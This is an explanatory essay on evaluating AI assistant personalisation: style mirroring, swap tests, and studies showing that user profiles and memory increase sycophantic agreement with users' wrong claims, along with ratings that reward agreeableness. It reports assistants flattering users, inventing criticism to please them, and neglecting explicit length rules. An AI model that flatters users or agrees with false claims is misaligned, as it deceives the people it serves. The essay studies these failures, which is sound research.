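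### When mirroring goes against the request

The way people write is a poor guide to what they want to read. Someone who sends long, hurried messages may want replies under 80 words because they are in a hurry, and someone who pastes in bullet points from work may be tired of reading them. An assistant that mirrors these users' style will give them the opposite of what they want.

When a user writes briefly and asks for brief replies, an assistant will reply briefly whether it is mirroring the user's style or following the request. Testers can separate the two by pairing each request, for brief or long replies, with both users who write briefly and users who write at length. The table gives invented average reply lengths for one question.

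| | User writes long messages | User writes short messages |
|---|---|---|
| No request about length | 220 words | 140 words |
| Asks for under 80 words | 110 words | 70 words |

The request halves the length of the replies for both users, but the long-winded user still gets 110 words. A test with only terse users would have missed this problem.

In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) created training data by rewriting existing conversations in the voices of invented users and writing new assistant replies to suit them. To isolate how a trained model responds to the user's voice, they had 300 requests each rewritten in 12 voices, keeping the request itself the same. Across the voices, the correlation between emojis in the message and in the reply was 0.39 for a model trained on the new data and 0.13 for one trained on the original conversations. The correlations for formality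 were 0.46 and 0.38.

Doan and colleagues describe this as adaptation to the user's style. Since only the model's writing style changed, it is closer to mirroring. Whether it counts in the model's favour depends on whether people who use emojis want emojis in the replies.

Another of their tests shows that adapting style to the user can make a model less likely to follow an explicit rule. It used 200 conversations that began with a checkable rule, such as staying under 80 words or writing at most three sentences. Without an added style, the replies followed the rule 86 per cent of the time. When the model also received a style chosen to suit the user's messages, compliance fell to 58 per cent. Putting the rule last and stating that it took priority raised compliance only to 66 per cent.

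These rules were in the system prompt, and assistants may follow rules from the user more reliably. In a separate trial, 94 of the users' later messages contained an explicit instruction about format or length. Replies with a matched style followed 87 per cent of these instructions, and replies without a matched style followed 84 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

### The swap test

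The swap test measures whether a reply suits the user it was written for better than it suits someone else. Suppose one user avoids crowds, another loves them, and both ask the assistant to plan a weekend in Venice. The tester shows both plans to each user, or to a judge who knows what that user has said, and asks which fits better. If the assistant has adapted, each user's own plan should win well over half the time. A plan that is simply better written will win with both users, so it counts once for adaptation and once against, and the average stays at 50 per cent.

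Doan and colleagues varied this test, using 604 conversations. They defined a set of reply styles, such as compact expert prose or a gentle tone for stressful subjects, and had a model pick the style that suited each invented user. A judge then compared a reply in the matched style with one in a random style, and preferred the matched style by 60.0 per cent to 39.9 per cent.

So the choice of style carried a little information about the user. A 60 per cent win rate means that matching mattered in about one conversation in five, assuming the matched style was never the worse fit and the judge guessed whenever it saw no difference.

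It is less clear that the matched style improved the replies. It tied, 49.7 to 50.1, with replies from a model that had received the description of the user but no separate style. The matched style may have beaten the random one mainly because a random style made replies worse. The judge, MiniMax-M2.5, may also have been biased toward the matched styles, because the same model matches styles to users in the *PersonaFactory* pipeline.

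The idea that a bad swap does most of the work has support from a more detailed study. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, had a small language model sort news articles into categories with the help of articles from a user's history. They then replaced that history with other people's:

| History the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
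| Assembled from other users' articles to match in category and content | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

An ordinary swap test, which compares the user's own history with a random user's, would show a gap of 10.1 points. Only 2.3 points of that gap came from the user's own history doing better than no history. The other 7.9 points came from the random user's history doing worse than no history (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

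Most of the gap also reflected topics more than the person. Someone who reads about sport and someone who reads about politics differ in their reading as well as in who they are, and swapping their histories changes both. When Romanova and colleagues gave the model only the category labels from each history, without any text, the gap between the user's own history and a random user's was still 86 per cent as large. With the closely matched histories, the gap was 0.9 points.

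Sorting news is very different from chatting, but the same remedy applies. The two users should ask about the same thing and differ only in the preference under test, as the two visitors to Venice do. Swapping the crowd-avoider's plan with a vegetarian's recipe would produce a high win rate, but it would show only that the assistant had answered the question.

Besides swapping the reply, testers can swap the user profile shown to the judge. In *UXBench Pro*, a judge that knew nothing about the user preferred the reply written without a profile in 62.5 per cent of comparisons. When the judge could read the user's profile, this fell to 54.8 per cent, still a slight majority. Scrambling the profile removed 57 per cent of that 7.7-point drop, so a little over four points depended on the profile being the right one, and the other three or so came from the judge having any profile at all.

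### Agreement that comes from knowing the user

An assistant that knows a user's opinions can seem attentive just by repeating them. To detect this, researchers use questions where there is independent evidence that the user is wrong, rather than matters of taste such as the jokes in a wedding speech.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students, who sent about 90 messages each. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts adapted from posts on an online forum, where members had decided that the poster was at fault. Each question ended with a version of "Was I wrong?" The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile summarising those conversations. A reply counted as too agreeable only if it gave no hint that the user had done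 anything wrong.

| Model | No context | With the conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

*Replies that found no fault with the user.*

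Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory profile raised the share of replies in which it found no fault from 30 per cent to about 75 per cent. The profile contained less about the student than the full conversations did, so the amount of information can't explain the increase. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile caused it.

They also gave the models conversations that contained nothing about any user. These raised agreement by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout, a large part of the increase from the students' own conversations. Some of that increase therefore comes from having a long context, whether or not it contains anything about the user.

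This experiment lacks a swap, in which a model receives somebody else's profile. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) included one in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages in which invented users make a claim, and labelled each claim in advance so that agreeing with a correct one would not count as a fault. They then tested 14 models.

| Added before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
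|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +7.0 points |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation about science and coding | +2.4 points |
| A long conversation about science and coding | −1.5 points |

Giving a model the user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Giving it another user's profile did not, so the increase wasn't caused just by including a description of a person or telling the model to take one into account.

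However, the swap has the weakness that Romanova and colleagues describe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to suit a particular invented user, so another user's profile was probably about different subjects. A stricter control would use the profile of somebody with the same job and interests but the opposite opinion. If the model still agreed with whatever the message claimed, the profile would have made it more agreeable in general. If it agreed less, it would have been following the profile's opinions.

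The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. In PrefEval, assistants also follow users' preferences less well after a long conversation, so an assistant that forgets its user may become less flattering as well as less helpful. Improving the assistant's memory could easily increase both flattery and helpfulness, but a test of lasting preferences would measure only the gain in helpfulness.

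### Why requests for coldness and criticism make the sharpest tests

If nearly all of an assistant's replies are friendly anyway, asking it to be friendly can change them very little, just as banning a rare word would. Requests that go against politeness can change the replies far more, and they rule out most ways of seeming to comply without doing so. An assistant asked for blunt criticism of a speech can't comply by using its default style. Even a cheerful acknowledgment slightly breaks the request, and agreeing with the user about the speech is what the user asked it not to do. With such requests, researchers can also see compliance fade, as with the cold replies that Reani and colleagues tracked.

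Tests of criticism need one more control, because an assistant can also criticize just to please the user. When a user asks for harsh comments, it may invent faults in a good speech. Testers can submit two versions of the speech, one with a serious flaw, such as the wrong name for the groom. A useful assistant will be blunt about both but will report a wrong name only in the version that has one. An assistant that is equally harsh about both has changed its tone without giving the user the honest opinion they wanted.

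Requests for coldness or criticism are a good way to find out whether a request has any effect. But they aren't typical of what people ask for, so the results don't give a good estimate of how often users get what they want.

### What users' ratings reward

When people rate how well an assistant has adapted to them, their ratings also depend on how warm it is and how much it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the replies of an overly agreeable assistant 9 per cent higher in quality than those of a less agreeable one, and trusted the overly agreeable assistant more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), average satisfaction was lower with an assistant designed to be objective than with an ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41), and so was average trust (3.73 against 4.26).

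In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose which one they would like to continue with. The agreeable assistant received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with a third if they had been evenly split. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. An assistant that only agreed with users could therefore score highly on a survey question such as "Did the assistant understand you?"

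More flattery doesn't always bring better ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies to accounts of personal and work conflicts. Ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or supportive ones, then fell for fawning ones. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, too, the ordinary assistant scored higher on average for satisfaction and trust than the two versions designed to flatter. People seem to penalize coldness more reliably than they reward flattery.

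The votes that companies use to train models show a similar, fairly weak pattern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. The winning reply was more agreeable in 28.4 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8 per cent, with no difference in the rest. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was deserved, but when users made moral or personal claims that were wrong, voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a collection of ratings from five countries, raters favoured the less agreeable reply to the same kind of claim by 2.3 points, so the result depends heavily on who does the rating and what they think they are rating.

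Ratings can also rise when a chatbot has not adapted to its users. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people through several sessions with a chatbot. Some used a version personalised from a survey, some used one with a memory, and a control group used one with neither. Participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence rose over the sessions by about the same amount in all three groups. Without the control group, the researchers might have attributed the increase to the memory.

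These experiments vary how agreeable or personalised an assistant is, but they do not test how people would rate one that is warm but ignores their instructions. Researchers could show users who have asked for replies of at most 80 words four versions of a reply, either warm or plain and either within the limit or over it. If users rated the warm 150-word reply above the plain 70-word one, their ratings would not measure whether the assistant had kept to the limit.

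### Is courtesy part of what users want?

Users who asked for short replies might object that they care more about kindness than length, and that a researcher who marks a kind but long reply as a failure is measuring the wrong thing. This objection has some merit, because people rarely list everything they want from a conversation, and politeness is an obvious thing to leave unsaid.

Some users say that attention is part of what helps them. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a trial of a chatbot that teaches mindfulness, one participant said it worked "first by acknowledging my emotions, and second by giving me concrete methods". *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites earlier research in which users of mental health chatbots complained mainly of generic replies and of having to start again each session. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026)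 found that some people valued ChatGPT's validation and defended it with ideas from psychotherapy, while others said they could no longer trust its opinion of anything.

Users may also welcome mirroring. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee cite earlier experiments in which people were often more satisfied with a partner who adopted their way of speaking, even when they knew the partner was a computer. An acknowledgment also gives the user a chance to correct a misunderstanding.

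This argument supports measuring courtesy, but not counting it as obedience. The participant in the mindfulness trial praised the chatbot for two things, and averaging them would hide the loss of either. The argument is also weakest for the users who matter most here, such as someone who has asked for blunt criticism and no praise. That user has already said how much courtesy they want, and an assistant that adds more is following its own default instead of the request.

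Asking narrower questions would help. *Less Is Personal* (2026) has people judge, without knowing which system wrote a text, whether it does the task, whether it matches the user's style and which version they prefer overall. For the wedding speech, a tester could ask the user whether the assistant found the real problems, whether it left out the praise, and whether they enjoyed reading the reply. A user who answers yes to the first two questions may have got exactly what they asked for, even if they didn't enjoy the reply.
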